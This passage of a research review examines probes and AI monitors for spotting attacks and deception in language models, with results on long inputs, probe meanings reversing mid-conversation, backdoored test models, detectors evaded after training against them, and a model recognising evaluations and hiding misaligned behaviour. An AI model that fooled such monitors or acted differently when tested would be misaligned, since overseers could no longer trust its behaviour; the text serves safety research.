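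A common probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a text. Suppose a 100-token request for an attack scores +10 per token and sits among 899,900 tokens of ordinary code that score −1. The average is almost exactly −1, so the probe raises no alarm. Using the highest score instead would catch the request, but each extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million set off an alarm, a text of 1,000 harmless tokens would do so 0.1% of the time and a text of 900,000 would do so 59% of the time.

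Both failures occurred in the tests. One of the probes that relied on the highest scores caught every long attack but also raised an alarm on most harmless long inputs. The probe that the researchers selected averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average:

| Classifier | False alarms, long inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | Missed attacks, several turns | Missed attacks, disguised by a model |
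|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe using highest scores | 82.1% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe, trained only on short inputs, fixes the problem with long ones. Training on long inputs would also have worked, but would have cost 22 times as much. The new design helped much less with attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Every classifier missed some attacks of each disguised kind, and the researchers conclude that protection against determined attackers is still far off.

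They also tested reliability by training every probe from 100 random starting points. Results varied substantially between runs, so the error rate from a single run may be unusually high or low. The probe's design mattered more than its starting point. The best design had a typical weighted error of 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for the linear probe. This measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and other weights could change the ranking.

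The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads every request. Using both gave the lowest error in the tests, with the probe classifying the clear cases and passing the uncertain 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The uncertainty in these comparisons is large, but the combination makes sense because more false alarms are acceptable when an alarm only triggers a second check than when it blocks a user directly.

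### When a direction changes its meaning

Even within one conversation, a probe can stop working as intended. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's open model Gemma 3 27B yes/no questions with each possible answer filled in, and trained a linear probe to score factual answers higher than false ones. They summarised its performance on a set of questions by

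margin = Σ [s(factual answer) − s(false answer)]

where s is the probe's score. The margin is positive if the probe mostly ranks the answers correctly and negative if it mostly ranks them backwards.

The researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin became negative, which suggests that the probe had been tracking which answer was appropriate rather than which was true. They therefore trained a new probe that also had to work on opposite day, and then replayed a conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. The new probe still ranked the answers to general science questions correctly, but it reversed its ranking on questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are felt experiences).

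The factual answer to that question is debatable. A second conversation, in which the chatbot promoted the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god, was less ambiguous and had the same effect. In a third, two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as Gemma took each side. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the representations follow the role the model is playing. They consider a lasting change in what the model treats as true a less likely explanation.

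The model's answers changed as well. It got 78% of the questions about chakras right before that conversation and none afterwards, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. The direction might therefore still predict the model's answers in its current role fairly well, but using it to check facts or detect lies would be dangerous. Testing the probe halfway through has to involve questions about the subject of the conversation, because its readings on general questions stay correct. Often, however, nobody has established the answers to the questions about that subject.

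The study covers few conversations and mostly one model. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and largely absent in a 4-billion-parameter one, so they may worsen as models grow. Steering could also have opposite effects at different points in the same conversation. Position also mattered, though less dramatically, in the maze experiment by Dimofte and colleagues.

### Belief and intent have no answer key

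Researchers lack a standard for what a model believes or intends, comparable to the known weight used to check a scale. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and they have very few.

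Some misleading behaviour is closer to a reflex. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, but it may do so without representing what Alice will believe. Similarly, a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. An experimenter could test this by varying what the owner believes and seeing whether the dog changes its behaviour. The same kind of test is possible with a model.

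Role play creates another ambiguity. Many test sets put a model in a fictional situation that encourages lying, and the model may treat this as an instruction to play a liar. A prompt can also change what the model represents as true, as the reversals in Gemma show. Someone who compares its answers in two conversations might then conclude that it lied in one of them, even though each answer matched what it represented as true at the time.

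*Rift* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. A probe trained on lies and honest answers from Qwen models also worked on two other model families, on lies that the researchers had elicited differently, and in other languages. It still worked across languages when the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length as the prompts for lies. The probe is therefore unlikely to depend on a quirk of one model or template. But if the prompts called for all of the lies, the probe could be detecting compliance with a request to say something false, which might be absent when a model deceives people for its own ends.

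### Partial remedies

Researchers can test a detector by training a model to have a particular trait, such as a hidden goal, and checking whether the detector finds it. In 2024 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied simple probes to models that had learned to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probes achieved an area under the ROC curve above 0.99, but the researchers warned that the training itself might have made the signal unusually easy to find. Smith and colleagues add that such a model may only be producing a trained response. The experimenter knows which behaviour the training rewarded, but not whether the model acquired the intention that the behaviour suggests.

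Another option is the narrower task of detecting statements that the model represents as false, whatever its purpose in making them, but researchers still have to establish which statements those are. They can also take labels from the model's written reasoning. If the model writes that it is about to mislead the user, that is a fairly clear example of deception. But anyone reading the text could catch such cases, so detecting them is little evidence that a method would work on a model that doesn't write down its plans.

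Agreement between methods is most useful when they have different weaknesses, because they are then less likely to share an error. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced written descriptions of activations, then checked what these suggested by changing the prompts and using other interpretability tools. Two tools that read the same activations could both misinterpret a direction whose meaning has changed, while an experiment with a rewritten prompt relies on the model's behaviour instead.

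A detector that works on today's models may also fail once developers use it in training. Training a model to avoid setting off a lie detector can make it more honest, but under other conditions it teaches the model to lie in ways the detector misses. The detector stops going off in both cases, so developers need a test that played no part in the training to tell them apart.

### How the laboratories see it

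In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had turned away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now chooses practical problems on which it can measure success, and tries simple methods such as probes before complicated ones. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on a set of existing tests, but was recognising them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for this recognition from its activations, the model showed misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases.

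The best direction for this came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoder features did no better. But an edit like this can have side effects, which the DeepMind team accepts are hard to rule out, so the 8% is an estimate of how the model would behave if it did not recognise a test. The team also warns against relying too much on any one benchmark, since a lie detector that only caught models admitting to a lie could get an excellent score and still miss strategic deception.

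Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later, and now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Some of the monitors that the company runs on its models in production already rely on tools that put internal activity into words, but the team does not yet trust these tools enough to make them a primary line of defence.

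The company still wants to develop these tools quickly, because reading what a model writes may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.
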